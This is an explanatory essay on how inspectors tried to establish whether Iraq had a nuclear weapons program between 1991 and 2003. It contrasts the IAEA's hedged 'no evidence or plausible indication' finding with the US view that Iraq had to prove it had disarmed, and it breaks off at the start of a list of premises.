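# Proving a negative: the evidence needed to declare that a state has no nuclear weapons program

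## What inspectors were asked to establish in Iraq

Nuclear verification checks whether a state is keeping its promise not to build nuclear weapons. Inspectors mostly count, weigh and sample the uranium and plutonium that the state has declared, and compare the results with its records. In Iraq, between 1991 and 2003, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the harder job of finding out whether a government with a record of hiding nuclear weapons work had any of it left. In March 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) told the Council that it had found "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived nuclear weapons program. The United States held that Iraq had to prove that it had disarmed and had failed to do so. War followed within two weeks. Both positions relied on demands that the Council had been making of Iraq for twelve years.

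### The agencies and the timeline

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire any. They also accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks their nuclear material and activities. Iraq was a party to the treaty. The UN Security Council also created two bodies specifically for Iraq. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), created in 1991, dealt with Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) replaced it in December 1999. The IAEA remained responsible for nuclear inspections throughout.

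This division matters because inspectors knew much more about some of Iraq's weapons programs than others. A UN panel of experts chaired by the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim reviewed all of them in early 1999. Amorim (1999), in *Letter Dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*, reported the panel's view that the IAEA had a "technically coherent picture" of the nuclear program, while UNSCOM had never accepted Iraq's account of its biological weapons as complete. A general complaint that Iraq had left weapons unaccounted for was much better founded for biological weapons and nerve agents than for nuclear weapons.

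Nuclear safeguards in the 1980s covered only what a state chose to declare. Baute (2004), writing in *Timeline Iraq* as head of the IAEA's Iraq office, concedes that this left enough loopholes for Iraq to start a secret weapons program and hide it for a decade. Inspectors uncovered the program only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War and had to let them in on the UN Security Council's terms. Even then, Iraq's first declarations were false. In September 1991, inspectors seized documents that showed how large the program was.

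The IAEA dismantled Iraq's nuclear program faster than Iraq disclosed it. By the end of 1992 the agency had destroyed or disabled most of the relevant plant and equipment, and in February 1994 it shipped the last highly enriched uranium to Russia. Yet until the summer of 1995 Iraq denied that Al Atheer, a site the inspectors had already demolished, had been its center for weapon design. It dropped the denial that August, when Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the supervisor of the weapons programs, fled the country and the government rushed to hand over documents before he could talk. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq*, a chronology of the inspections, the new material revealed a crash effort in 1990 to build a bomb in less than a year.

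On 16 December 1998 all the inspectors left, hours before American and British air strikes. Inspectors then had almost no access for nearly four years. From January 2000 the IAEA made routine visits to a declared nuclear site, as the treaty obliged Iraq to allow, but the agency made clear that these visits could not tell it whether Iraq was working in secret elsewhere. Inspections under the Council's mandate resumed on 27 November 2002 and ended on 17 March 2003, when the IAEA withdrew its staff after a warning of imminent military action.

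Up to 1998, the inspectors mostly had to establish what Iraq had once possessed and whether all of it was gone. By then, according to the IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* of April 2003, no nuclear disarmament issue remained unresolved, though some questions about the past were still open, such as how far Iraq had got with weapon design and who abroad had helped. Because of the gap in inspections, the main question from 2002 was whether Iraq had restarted its program, which could not be settled by a complete inventory of the old one.

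### What the Council demanded

UN Security Council *Resolution 687*, passed on 3 April 1991, set the terms of the cease-fire. Iraq had to give up nuclear weapons, the material for them, their components, and any related research or manufacturing facilities. It had fifteen days to declare the location, amount and type of everything on that list. It then had to hand its weapon-usable material to the IAEA and accept inspection, destruction and lasting surveillance. The IAEA had to begin inspections at once, at the sites Iraq declared and any others UNSCOM named. It had 45 days to draw up a plan of destruction and another 45 to carry it out, though the work took until early 1994. It also had to design a permanent system of ongoing monitoring and verification to detect any revival of the weapons program.

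The ban covered everything from finished bombs to nuclear weapons research facilities, so anyone reporting that Iraq was complying had to rule out secret laboratories as well as weapons.

By 1999 the inspectors had left Iraq, and the Council was divided over how to get them back. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1284* (1999) offered Iraq more definite terms. UNMOVIC and the IAEA would each list the "key remaining disarmament tasks", and what each task required of Iraq had to be "clearly defined and precise". If both bodies then reported 120 days of cooperation "in all respects", the Council intended to suspend the trade sanctions for 120 days at a time. China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstained. France's representative complained that the criteria for lifting sanctions were ambiguous, according to the summary in the United Nations' *Security Council Establishes New Monitoring Commission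 for Iraq Adopting Resolution 1284 (1999)* (1999). Iraq rejected the arrangement. Inspections resumed three years later, and the IAEA drew up its list of nuclear tasks and sent it to the Council on 20 March 2003, three days after its inspectors had left.

The third text, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1441* (2002), is the one that governments argued over in 2003. In it, the Council decided that Iraq "has been and remains in material breach" of its obligations. In treaty law, a material breach is a violation serious enough to entitle the other parties to suspend or end the agreement. The Council had applied the term to Iraq as early as August 1991. Because the agreement was a cease-fire, the finding implied that fighting could resume. But the Council gave Iraq a "final opportunity to comply with its disarmament obligations" before it would consider the consequences.

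Iraq had 30 days to supply a "currently accurate, full, and complete declaration" of all its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programs, including civilian nuclear work. It had to give inspectors immediate access to any site, including presidential compounds. It also had to name everyone who had worked on the programs and let inspectors interview people in private, abroad if the inspectors chose. The inspectors could freeze a site while they searched it and destroy any prohibited items they found.

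The Council also defined a further material breach as "false statements or omissions" in the declaration "and" a failure to comply and cooperate fully. On a plain reading, the "and" means that a faulty declaration was not enough by itself. If the heads of the two inspectorates reported a failure, the Council would meet "to consider the situation". The Council also recalled its earlier warnings of "serious consequences" but did not specify them. The UN Security Council adopted the text unanimously on 8 November 2002, which was possible partly because each member could interpret it in its own way. The Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolution 1441* observed that members still differed on which Iraqi violations might justify military action.

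### What a nuclear weapons program consists of

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. In practice this is highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium contains less than one percent uranium-235, the useful isotope, and enrichment raises that share. Plutonium forms inside reactor fuel, and a state extracts it from the spent fuel through a chemical process called reprocessing. The state must also build the weapon itself. Iraq had chosen an implosion design, in which shaped high explosives squeeze a core of fissile material until it explodes. That takes calculations, explosives tests, precision parts, and people with the necessary skills.

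Iraq had worked on most of the production chain. It extracted uranium from phosphate ore at Al Qaim and converted it at Al Jesira. It favored electromagnetic separation for enrichment in the 1980s, but also had a centrifuge group from 1987 to 1991 and researched laser enrichment.

Some of these activities are much easier to hide than others. Work with nuclear material tends to leave traces. The IAEA's December 2002 survey of Iraq's rivers and canals was sensitive enough to detect the radioactive isotopes that Iraq was legally using in medicine. Producing fissile material also takes equipment that a state has to buy or build, and buildings to put it in. Even so, the work can go undiscovered if nobody looks. Before 1991, Iraq did much of its secret work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, its main nuclear research center.

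Weapon design can proceed without nuclear material, and much of the work can be kept in filing cabinets. In January 2003 inspectors found a large number of documents on laser enrichment in a former scientist's home. The high explosive HMX was also hard to account for. Iraq had held 228 tonnes of it under IAEA seal in 1998, and declared that it had since moved 32 tonnes elsewhere for civilian use, some of it to cement plants for blasting. The inspectors followed the paperwork and found traces of HMX at the declared sites, but the IAEA reported that there is no technical method of verifying how much of an explosive was detonated in a quarry. The agency also considered this part of the program important because a state with a working design could skip enrichment if it smuggled in the material.

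A statement that Iraq had "no nuclear weapons program" combined claims that inspectors could support to different degrees. They could say a lot about whether Iraq had large-scale enrichment, but rather less about whether a few people had drawings.

### Four questions in one

The argument of early 2003 was usually about whether Iraq "had disarmed". That phrase runs together four questions:

1. Did a program exist?
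2. Who had to show whether it did?
3. How strong did the evidence have to be?
4. What should happen if doubt remained?

Only the existence of a program is a plain matter of fact. ElBaradei told the Security Council on 27 January 2003 that his inspectors were verifying "the existence or absence" of a nuclear program (*The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, IAEA). Iraq could violate its obligations without having such a program. It had tried to buy high-strength aluminum tubes, which some governments took for centrifuge parts. ElBaradei reported that the tubes appeared to suit the conventional rockets Iraq said they were for, but that the attempt to buy them still violated Resolution 687.

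The burden of proof determines which side loses if a question stays unresolved. On sanctions, the texts place it fairly clearly on Iraq. Under Resolution 687, the ban on Iraqi exports would lapse only upon "Council agreement" that Iraq had done everything required of it, so any one of the five permanent members could keep the ban in place by voting against such a finding. The 1999 terms were softer but still put the burden on Iraq. Each suspension of sanctions would run out unless the Council renewed it, and would end on the fifth working day after an adverse report unless the Council decided otherwise. The American representative said at the time that, with its history of "cheat and retreat", Iraq could expect no benefit of the doubt. These rules apply to trade, however, and Resolution 1441 contains no comparable default for the use of force, only a meeting at which the Council would consider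 what to do. It would take a further argument to show that Iraq also bore the burden of proof for avoiding an invasion.

The Council never set a standard of proof, meaning how strong the evidence had to be for the conclusion to be accepted. Taken literally, phrases like "full and verified completion" in Resolution 1441 suggest something close to certainty. The specialists thought certainty was impossible. In 1999 the panel under Amorim repeated that "some uncertainty is inevitable" when a country-wide search "aims to prove the absence of readily concealable objects or activities", and that how much uncertainty to accept "is a policy judgement". ElBaradei offered the Council "credible assurance" within a few months, but nobody had defined that term by a number or a test.

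What to do about the remaining doubt depends on the consequences of the alternatives, and inspectors have no special authority to judge those. The panel suggested tighter monitoring. The IAEA had already based its monitoring plan on the pessimistic assumption that Iraq still knew how to exploit any relevant material it obtained, so that unanswered questions about the past need not delay monitoring. Someone could accept that Iraq bore the burden of proof and had not met it, and still think that more inspectors were a better response than military force.

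### Two ways of being wrong

A search can miss something that exists, which is a false negative, or report something that does not, which is a false positive. The standard example of a false negative is the decade before 1991, when inspectors visited Iraq's declared installations while a weapons program developed in other buildings. During the gap in inspections after 1998, Baute recalls, people accepted false positives by taking at face value the most pessimistic readings of "fuzzy intelligence" and worst cases extrapolated from Iraq's attempted purchases. Documents that several states gave the IAEA about a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq turned out to be forgeries. By mid-2004, after more than a year of occupation, a dedicated American-led search had found nothing that contradicted the agency's finding that the program had not revived.

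Safeguards inspectors have technical names for both errors. The IAEA (2022), in its *Safeguards Glossary*, speaks of a false alarm when a test indicates that material is missing and none is, and of non-detection when material has gone and the test fails to show it. Detection probability is the chance that a search finds the thing if it is there. For declared stocks, inspectors can choose it in advance. Suppose a store holds $N$ items and a thief would have to tamper with at least $D$ of them to get enough material. If the inspectors will tolerate a probability $\beta$ of missing the theft, they should check

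$$n = N\,(1 - \beta^{1/D})$$

items, rounded up. With 100 drums and five tampered ones, a 90% chance of catching at least one takes 37 checks, and a 50% chance takes 13. (The formula assumes that a check on a tampered drum always exposes it.)

In this routine work the agency starts by assuming that nothing is missing, and it generally keeps the risk of a false alarm to around 1%. It accepts a much larger risk of non-detection, aiming for a 90% chance of detection at its "high" level of verification and 20% at its "low" level. This gives the state the benefit of the doubt, which is the reverse of how the Council treated Iraq over sanctions.

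The formula also needs a value for $N$. Inspectors can sample a storeroom from its inventory, but nobody had a list of the places in Iraq where a secret workshop might be. Nobody could therefore use the formula to calculate how likely the inspectors of 2003 were to have missed one.

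## The IAEA's position: report the search, the result and the remaining doubt

The IAEA had no figure for the chance that its inspectors had missed something, so it told the Security Council where they had looked, what they had found and what they could not rule out. It left the Council to decide whether the remaining doubt was tolerable. The agency had settled on this way of reporting by 1997 and used it again in 2003.

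### The wording of 1997 and 1998

By October 1997 inspectors had been working in Iraq for more than six years. In the IAEA's *Fourth consolidated report of the Director General* (1997), Hans Blix, who then headed the agency, reviewed Iraq's old program component by component. The main paragraphs appear in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Saddam's Iraq* (2000), the record of a hearing. Most of the entries have the same form. Inspectors had destroyed all *known* plants for making pure uranium compounds on an industrial scale, and they held all *known* purchased uranium compounds. Beyond that, Blix wrote that there were "no indications" that Iraq had succeeded in building a weapon, had acquired weapon-usable material from elsewhere, or could still make such material in useful amounts.

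The agency based the step from "known" to "no indications" on the technically coherent picture it had built of the program. Inspectors checked Iraq's declarations against Iraqi documents, information from supplier countries and, where necessary, what they dug up at sites where Iraq had buried destroyed equipment. A state that hides a large enrichment plant must also hide the uranium that feeds it, the machines inside it and the people who run it, so its declarations should eventually conflict with the other evidence. By 1997 the inspectors had found no significant conflict.

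This reasoning does not rule out a second set of facilities with its own supplies and staff, because such a set would not change the inspectors' picture of the first. Blix called this possibility remote, but because of it he offered "no absolute assurances" that Iraq's declaration was complete. He added that inspectors could not guarantee the absence of small items such as centrifuge parts or copies of weapons documents. The same passage contains the sentence about inevitable uncertainty that Amorim's panel repeated in 1999, and the remark that how much uncertainty to accept is a policy judgement.

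On 24 November 1997 the leader of the IAEA's Iraq team told the Council that this judgement was "not a technical one". According to notes that Annan (1997) forwarded to the Council in *Letter dated 3 December 1997 from the Secretary-General*, he said the agency's role was to submit factual reports. The Council was to decide whether to interpret the facts favorably. This division makes sense, because an inspector can know how sensitive a water test is without knowing how much risk of an Iraqi bomb other governments should accept. But the inspectors were also best placed to estimate how large the doubt was, and they offered little more than the word "remote".

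The team leader also discussed five matters that Iraq had not cleared up. One concerned offers of foreign help. In 1996 a senior official of Iraq's atomic energy commission volunteered that he kept a file of such offers and would make it available. The person responsible for the file then turned out to be on vacation or sick leave, and in July 1997 the inspectors learned that the file no longer existed. Another matter was a government committee under the deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, which Iraq described in May 1997 and later said had never existed. The IAEA kept pursuing this because such a committee might still be directing concealment. The agency also looked for a government decree abandoning the weapons program, but Iraq answered that there was none. The agency therefore had no document showing when, or whether, Iraq had decided to stop, though none of this was evidence of an active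 program.

Mohamed ElBaradei, who took over from Blix at the end of 1997, had to explain the formula to the public after news stories in 1998 predicted that the agency was about to give Iraq a clean bill of health. In an article on the IAEA's website, he replied that "no indication" is not the same as "no existence". A search can find no indication of something that is still in the country.

The agency made stronger statements when it had grounds for them. In the autumn of 1997, a dispute over American inspectors interrupted its work in Iraq for 23 days. According to the United Nations' *IAEA Calls It 'Highly Unlikely' That Iraq Engaged in Proscribed Activities* (1997), ElBaradei considered it "highly unlikely" that Iraq had done anything prohibited during the interruption. The inspectors had known where the equipment was when they stopped work. The IAEA's *The Implementation of United Nations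 Security Council Resolutions Relating to Iraq* (1998) records that on their return they carried out 49 inspections and radiation surveys in ten days, and found that Iraq had declared everything it had moved and had put it all back.

After the four-year gap that began in December 1998, the agency had no such baseline and drew no conclusion. In the IAEA's *DGs Press Briefing at the General Conference*, from September 2002, ElBaradei refused to say anything definite until inspectors had gone back. He told reporters that inspections could not provide complete certainty, but that "even a 90% level of assurance" would be better than what the agency had from outside. The figure seems to have been an illustration, since he gave no method for arriving at it. He was just as reticent about North Korea, saying in remarks that the United Nations circulated on 17 March 2003 that the agency "cannot provide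 any assurance" about that country's nuclear activities. He could have said, truthfully, that the IAEA had no evidence of a weapon there, but people would have wrongly assumed that inspectors had searched for one.

### The search of 2002 and 2003

When inspections resumed on 27 November 2002, the IAEA first had to find out what had happened to the sites, equipment and people it had known in 1998. It then investigated what Iraq might have done since, following up satellite pictures, leads from other governments and its own analysis.

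According to the IAEA's April report, teams averaging 14 inspectors and other experts had carried out 237 inspections by 17 March 2003, about two a day. They had inspected more than 1,600 buildings at some 148 locations, 27 of them new. They gave no warning of the vast majority of inspections, and Iraq let them into every site they asked to see, including presidential compounds and private homes. The IAEA (2003) told the Council in a written update that, by late January, inspectors had visited all eight sites where other governments had suspected nuclear work and had found no sign of it.

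Inspectors also looked for traces of nuclear material outside the buildings. In December they took 91 samples in a survey of Iraq's main watercourses, and over the whole period they collected another 85 samples of various kinds, including surface wipes. Three air samplers, two of them mobile, went back into operation. A vehicle carrying radiation detectors covered about 8,000 kilometers in 75 days, through military and industrial sites and city streets.

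Radiation detectors cannot show what a state has bought, so the IAEA sent technical experts, customs investigators and computer specialists to trading companies and to the purchasing departments of state factories. They copied about 4,000 pages and retrieved 100 gigabytes of data on tenders, contracts and deliveries. In April the agency was still reviewing this material.

The interviews were the weakest part of the search. Iraq eventually supplied a list of 430 key technical staff from the old program, and inspectors talked to many people at their workplaces. But they managed to interview only 17 people under the special powers of Resolution 1441, with the agency choosing the people and the places. The first refused to talk without an Iraqi observer in the room. Later ones came alone but wanted to tape the conversation and keep the tape. Only two agreed to speak in private with no recording.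 In his 7 March statement to the Council, which is on the IAEA's website, ElBaradei said that interviews abroad might be the best way to ensure that people spoke freely. The agency had settled the arrangements for these, including guarantees of asylum, but had not held any when it withdrew. It had spoken to three Iraqis already in exile.

This gap is serious because a few people doing calculations for a weapon would release no radiation and might not need to buy anything unusual. Talking to someone who knew them would be one of the few ways to find out about the work, but almost everyone the inspectors questioned had reason to think the government would hear their answers.

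### Machines, people and the routes to a bomb

The IAEA reviewed Iraq's capabilities by considering what a new program would need and by checking whether Iraq had resumed any stage of making a bomb.

Iraq's industry had deteriorated badly. At most sites, sophisticated equipment had gone without regular maintenance, foreign support had ended and many skilled people had left. Inspectors accounted for every critical machine tool they had tagged before 1998, although a few sites had acquired new tools or repaired old ones. Less than a third of the group that had developed centrifuges between 1987 and 1991 still worked for the company that succeeded it, and its core expertise appeared to have dispersed.

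These observations are better evidence than a failure to find something. A ruined workshop counts against a revival even if the inspectors never entered the right building, because a hidden plant would have needed machines and engineers from the same reduced supply. The observations are weaker evidence against small-scale work, because many of the old program's scientists, whom the IAEA had described in 1998 as "a considerable intellectual resource", were still in the country.

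The agency could be more definite about uranium it already held than about other stages of production. In December 2002 its inspectors counted, weighed and measured the sealed stock at Tuwaitha and found no discrepancy. The phosphate plant at Al Qaim was still making fertilizer, but nobody had rebuilt the unit that had extracted uranium there. New information also allowed the agency to revise its earlier estimate of how much uranium had stuck inside the equipment at Al Jesira, which reduced the amount it could not account for.

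The IAEA saw no sign of electromagnetic separation, and the laser documents from the scientist's home contained nothing to suggest research after 1991. The agency had reported in 1997 that Iraq's plan for a plutonium production reactor had not gone beyond a feasibility study. In the last weeks, the inspectors spent most of their technical effort on centrifuges, because the purchases that worried other governments suggested a centrifuge program.

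The IAEA was more tentative about the design and assembly of a weapon. It had found "no indication" of such work after 1991, but said it would have needed more time to reach a definitive conclusion. It made no similar reservation about electromagnetic or laser enrichment. The difference is reasonable because design work leaves little physical trace, but it means the agency was least sure about the part of a program that mattered most if Iraq could smuggle in its fissile material.

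### How firmly the IAEA judged each lead

The agency's most emphatic finding was about documents describing a uranium sale by Niger. On 27 January 2003 it told the Council that it could draw no conclusion about uranium imports without more specific information. After several states supplied the documents, its experts compared their form, contents and signatures with genuine correspondence from Niger's government. On 7 March ElBaradei told the Council that the documents were "not authentic" and that the specific allegations were therefore unfounded, and by April the agency was calling the documents forged.

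In April the IAEA warned that the forgery did not automatically mean Iraq had never sought to import uranium. Showing that a document is false removes a reason to believe its story, but it isn't evidence that the opposite is true. Another complication was that Iraq itself had described a visit by one of its officials to Niger and other African countries in February 1999, and suggested that this trip might have given rise to the reports.

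The aluminum tubes took longer to assess, and the IAEA's wording changed as the work went on. On 9 January it reported that the tubes' specifications "appear to be consistent" with rockets, and that the tubes were not directly suitable for centrifuges, though Iraq could have modified them. On 27 January it wrote that the tubes appeared "prima facie" to be for rockets. On 14 February, according to the IAEA's text of his statement, ElBaradei was still asking whether Iraq had wanted them for centrifuges. He had asked Iraq to explain why it allowed only very slight deviations from the tubes' specified dimensions.

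Iraq answered with design papers, purchase records, samples and the minutes of committee meetings. According to these, its engineers had set the original tolerances before 1987 by measuring a few imported rockets. The project kept stalling, and each time a new committee changed the specifications. Iraqi officials said they needed more tubes because bad storage and weather had ruined most of the 160,000 they had imported in 1988 and 1989.

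On 7 March ElBaradei told the Council that Iraq's attempts to buy the tubes were "not likely" to have been related to centrifuges, and that it was "highly unlikely" Iraq could have managed the redesign needed to use them in one. The second conclusion is stronger, which fits the evidence. Inspectors had to infer Iraq's purpose largely from documents Iraq had handed over, but the agency's centrifuge manufacturing experts could judge the engineering of the redesign for themselves.

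At the end of the same statement, however, ElBaradei shortened all this to "no indication" that Iraq had tried to import tubes for centrifuges. This is less informative because it could also describe a lead that nobody had investigated, and it omits the agency's view that it had a credible alternative explanation.

The agency's finding on Iraq's magnets was mixed. A gas centrifuge can use a strong magnet in its bearing, and Iraq had declared stocks of magnets in twelve designs. The agency's experts visited factories, read drawings and tested samples, and established that none of the magnets would work in such a bearing without modification. But Iraq had also signed a contract in June 2001 for a magnet production line. The experts thought the purchase made economic sense, and Iraqi documents and staff indicated that the contract would not go ahead. ElBaradei reported no sign of prohibited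 work, but he told the Council that Iraq probably had the expertise to make magnets suitable for centrifuges and that the agency would keep watching the equipment. Iraq might use that expertise later. In April the agency added that Iraq had not achieved the capability to produce such magnets, while inquiries with foreign manufacturers continued.

More evidence of the same kind would not have settled the question of Iraq's HMX. Inspectors had resealed the remaining stock of about 196 tonnes. Iraq stated that it had mixed the 32 tonnes it moved with sulfur to make 45.6 tonnes of industrial explosive, and nobody could measure how much of that had exploded in quarries. ElBaradei told the Council in February that the agency might never reach a final conclusion. It could only examine how Iraq's mining industry normally used explosives and interview people from the old research program, which would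 show whether the account was reasonable but would not confirm the quantity.

### From "no evidence" to "no plausible indication"

The overall finding became stronger in the course of the search, though by less than the number of inspections might suggest.

| Date in 2003 | Inspections | Locations | Overall finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 January | 109 | 88 | No evidence of ongoing prohibited activities; some laboratory results outstanding |
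| 27 January | 139 | 106 | No evidence so far that Iraq had revived its program |
| 14 February | 177 | 125 | No evidence so far of ongoing prohibited activities; several issues undecided |
| 7 March | 218 | 141 | "No evidence or plausible indication" of a revival |
| 17 March (reported in April) | 237 | 148 | The same, with the investigation unfinished |

"Ongoing activities" and "revival" differ slightly in meaning, since a laboratory that ran in 2000 and closed in 2001 would be a revival but not an ongoing activity. Only a finding about revival answers the question raised by the four-year gap, and that finding needs evidence about the past as well as the present.

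The IAEA did not explain what "plausible indication" added on 7 March, but its work in the preceding weeks suggests an answer. Evidence of a program would be something like enriched uranium on a swab or a working centrifuge. An indication is a weaker sign that a program might exist, such as a new building on a satellite picture or an order for suspicious tubes. There had been plenty of these, so the agency could not have told the Council that there were none. It could say that inspectors had examined the main ones and that none still looked like a good reason to suspect a revival.

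This would also explain the timing. On 27 January the agency had no evidence of a revival, but it had not yet resolved two serious leads, the tubes and a report about uranium. By 7 March the Niger documents had turned out to be false and the tubes had a credible explanation.

The extra words therefore covered more than the earlier formula, but they also required more judgement, because someone has to decide what is plausible. A government that distrusted Iraq's paperwork could look at the same tubes and still find the centrifuge explanation plausible. The phrase was also slightly premature, because on the day ElBaradei first used it, he told the Council that the agency was still reviewing the magnets. Its work on HMX and the purchasing records was also unfinished.

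### Why the agency wanted two to three more months

In April the IAEA made clear that, despite its finding, it had not finished investigating the years from 1998 to 2002. With continued cooperation from Iraq and no unforeseen problems, it would have needed another two to three months to give the Council "credible assurance" that there had been no revival.

"No evidence so far" describes only the state of an investigation, and it can be true on the first day. Credible assurance would have been a conclusion about Iraq. To defend it, the agency would have had to show that it had covered every asset a program needs and every process for developing a weapon. It had not finished either review, and it still had to analyze the purchasing data, question foreign suppliers and arrange interviews abroad.

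Verifying that a weapon is absent also takes longer than verifying that one has been destroyed. The Acronym Institute's *A Peaceful Path to Disarmament* (2003) reproduces the draft work program of UNMOVIC, which Blix by then headed. If Iraq presented a prohibited missile, inspectors could verify its destruction within days or weeks. If Iraq said it had none, they might have to collect documents, samples and testimony instead. UNMOVIC expected this to take months if Iraq actively helped. ElBaradei's estimate had fallen from as much as a year in September 2002 to "the next few months" in January 2003.

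Iraq's cooperation would affect both the speed and the quality of the result. ElBaradei said in February that inspectors could use intrusive inspections to assess whether a state had a nuclear weapons program even without its full cooperation. But he also told the Council that the high degree of assurance it required in Iraq's case depended on full cooperation. By January Iraq was giving inspectors access to sites on request, and he wanted it to volunteer documents and people that they did not know to ask for.

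On 27 January ElBaradei said he expected to be able to provide assurance that Iraq had no nuclear weapons program, as long as nothing exceptional turned up. This should have made the Council uneasy, because when an investigator names the likely answer in advance, others may suspect that he will stop looking once he has it. His condition offers some protection against that. On 7 March he promised only an "objective and thorough assessment", which was better wording because it did not predict the result.

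The agency never got the time inside Iraq, so it continued working with the samples and records it had already collected. In October it reported that this work had not changed the finding, according to UN News' *IAEA finds no evidence of revival of Iraqi nuclear weapons programme* (2003).

### Monitoring as insurance

The IAEA wrote in April that even credible assurance would have had "a degree of uncertainty". It gave this as its reason for planning to move to a reinforced system of ongoing monitoring and verification, which it described as a deterrent to a new program and as insurance against one. Inspectors would also have been able to keep looking for past activities.

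If inspectors had missed a set of centrifuge drawings, Iraq would still have had to obtain materials, set up machines, gather staff and process uranium to make a bomb. Each step would have given the inspectors another chance to detect the work. ElBaradei made this argument in a June 1998 letter, which the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations printed. He wrote that the risk from Iraq lay "not in the past, but in the present and the future", and that monitoring was the protection against it.

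The Nuclear Control Institute, an American advocacy group, considered it premature to shift from investigation to monitoring. ElBaradei replied that both used the same techniques and the same unlimited rights of access. The figures support him on how active the monitoring was. In the year to August 1998, the agency carried out 473 monitoring inspections at some 180 locations, 66 of which it had never inspected before. It and UNSCOM also regularly visited sites just because they had suitable equipment, without any evidence that Iraq was misusing them. In 2003, the agency planned round-the-clock camera surveillance of machines that might be able to shape centrifuge tubes, although it thought Iraq was highly unlikely to be able to make the tubes accurately enough.

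"Alarm", the word UNMOVIC used for its own long-term monitoring, might have been better than "insurance", because an alarm helps only with the dangers it can detect. In 1997 and again in 1998, the IAEA told the Council that monitoring could not guarantee the detection of weapon studies on a computer or of a small group of centrifuges under development. If Iraq acquired weapon-usable material directly from abroad, that would pose a "severe technical challenge", and the agency would have to rely heavily on other countries' controls. The original search was also most likely to miss largely these same things. Monitoring was therefore a good safeguard against errors about large-scale production, which were already improbable, but a much weaker one against errors about design work or smuggled material.

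It also depended on Iraq's continued consent. On 5 August 1998 Iraq announced that it would limit inspectors to the sites it routinely declared and some environmental sampling, and would no longer help them investigate the old program. Within a week, ElBaradei told the Council that the level of assurance had fallen significantly. The inspectors left four months later, so the agency could no longer protect itself against a mistaken finding, and Iraq was free to exploit any mistake.

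## The US position: Iraq had to prove that it had disarmed

The Bush administration agreed with the IAEA that inspectors could not rule out hidden items in a country determined to hide them. It concluded that a search that found nothing would not prove that Iraq had disarmed, and that Iraq itself had to remove the doubt. It made this case most fully on 23 January 2003, four days before the inspectors were due to report to the Security Council, in a White House paper on disarmament and a speech in New York by Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense.

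### Auditors and detectives

The White House's *What Does Disarmament Look Like?* (2003) compares Iraq with South Africa, Ukraine and Kazakhstan, which had all given up nuclear weapons. In each of those three countries, top leaders decided to disarm, national bodies carried out the decision, and the government was open with outsiders. According to the paper, "The true measure of cooperation is to answer questions without being asked." In Iraq, the White House said, thousands of people worked under Saddam Hussein's son Qusay to hide documents and material from about 200 UN and IAEA staff.

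The White House was willing to accept some negative findings. It quoted as a success the IAEA's 1994 conclusion that there were "no indications to suggest" that South Africa's declared inventory was incomplete. The IAEA had used almost the same words about Iraq in 1997. The administration trusted the South African finding because the government there had opened its files and let its scientists talk.

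Wolfowitz (2003), in *Deputy Secretary Wolfowitz Speech on Iraq Disarmament*, used this comparison to define the inspectors' job. Inspectors could confirm that a willing country had disarmed, but they could not disarm an unwilling one, because "it is Iraq's job to disarm itself". He compared them to auditors, who do not have "to prove where the embezzler has stashed his money" when they find a discrepancy in the books; the party being audited has to explain it. If inspectors had to look for weapons that Iraq was lying about, he argued, they would become detectives, "climbing through tunnels and searching private homes". He called sending a few hundred people to do that in a country the size of California "a fool's errand".

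He was right about the number of inspectors. In mid-February 2003 there were about 100 UNMOVIC inspectors and 15 from the IAEA in Iraq. But most of his examples of things they would never find were documents or trucks carrying biological laboratories. His one example of nuclear equipment on the move was from 1991, when Iraq drove electromagnetic separators out of the back of a military base as inspectors arrived at the front. Iraq needed tank transporters to move them, and the inspectors still found them.

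Inspectors could also do some detective work if they had a lead. A week before the speech, a tip from an intelligence agency had taken them to the private home where they found the documents on laser enrichment. The White House reasonably cited this find as evidence that Iraq was hiding things, but it was also evidence that inspectors could find some of what Iraq hid.

Wolfowitz answered that such tips were scarce. He said American intelligence was far from all-seeing and depended heavily on people who talked. The size of Iraq's nuclear program had "stunned" Washington after the 1991 war, despite the efforts of American and Israeli intelligence and years of IAEA inspections.

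Wolfowitz also said that if Iraq chose to comply, "we would know it", because officials would encourage people to help the inspectors, nobody would spy on the inspection teams, and above all Iraqi scientists would speak freely. Iraq could therefore have provided at least part of what the administration was asking for. But he expected a full declaration to reveal programs that American intelligence had probably not discovered, and Iraq could reveal such programs only if they existed.

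### Rumsfeld on the absence of evidence

The best-known slogan of the American case, "the absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", predates the inspections it is usually associated with. Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, used it at NATO on 6 June 2002 (Rumsfeld, 2002, *Press Conference*). A journalist had asked what he meant by suggesting that the threat from terrorism and weapons of mass destruction was worse than the facts showed. Rumsfeld replied that he had reviewed old intelligence on important countries and checked when the agencies had learned of significant events. Sometimes they had found out two years late, and in some cases eleven to thirteen. He used the slogan to restate his point that analysts allowed for the gaps they knew about, but not for things it had never occurred to them to look for.

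Rumsfeld was talking about threat assessments in general. Earlier that year, he recalls in *Known and Unknown*, he had made a similar point when a journalist cited reports that found no link between Saddam Hussein and terrorists seeking such weapons. Neither remark followed a search like the one inspectors began in Iraq that November.

Once that search was under way, Rumsfeld went further, suggesting on 15 January 2003 that the inspectors' failure to find new evidence "could be evidence in and of itself of Iraq's non-cooperation" (Rumsfeld 2003, *DoD News Briefing*). The previous June, he had argued only that finding nothing leaves the question open. His later suggestion is much harder to defend, because inspectors would also find nothing if there were nothing to find. An empty search is a sign of concealment only if there are already other grounds for thinking that Iraq had something to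 conceal.

Rumsfeld had a fair complaint about his critics, though. He said that if the inspectors had found something, opponents of war might have argued that inspections were working and needed more time. Now that the inspectors had found nothing, the same people were citing that as a reason not to fight.

### How the argument works

The administration never set out its argument as a formal proof, but it relied on four premises:

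1. Iraq had a legal duty to declare its weapons programs and show what had become of them.
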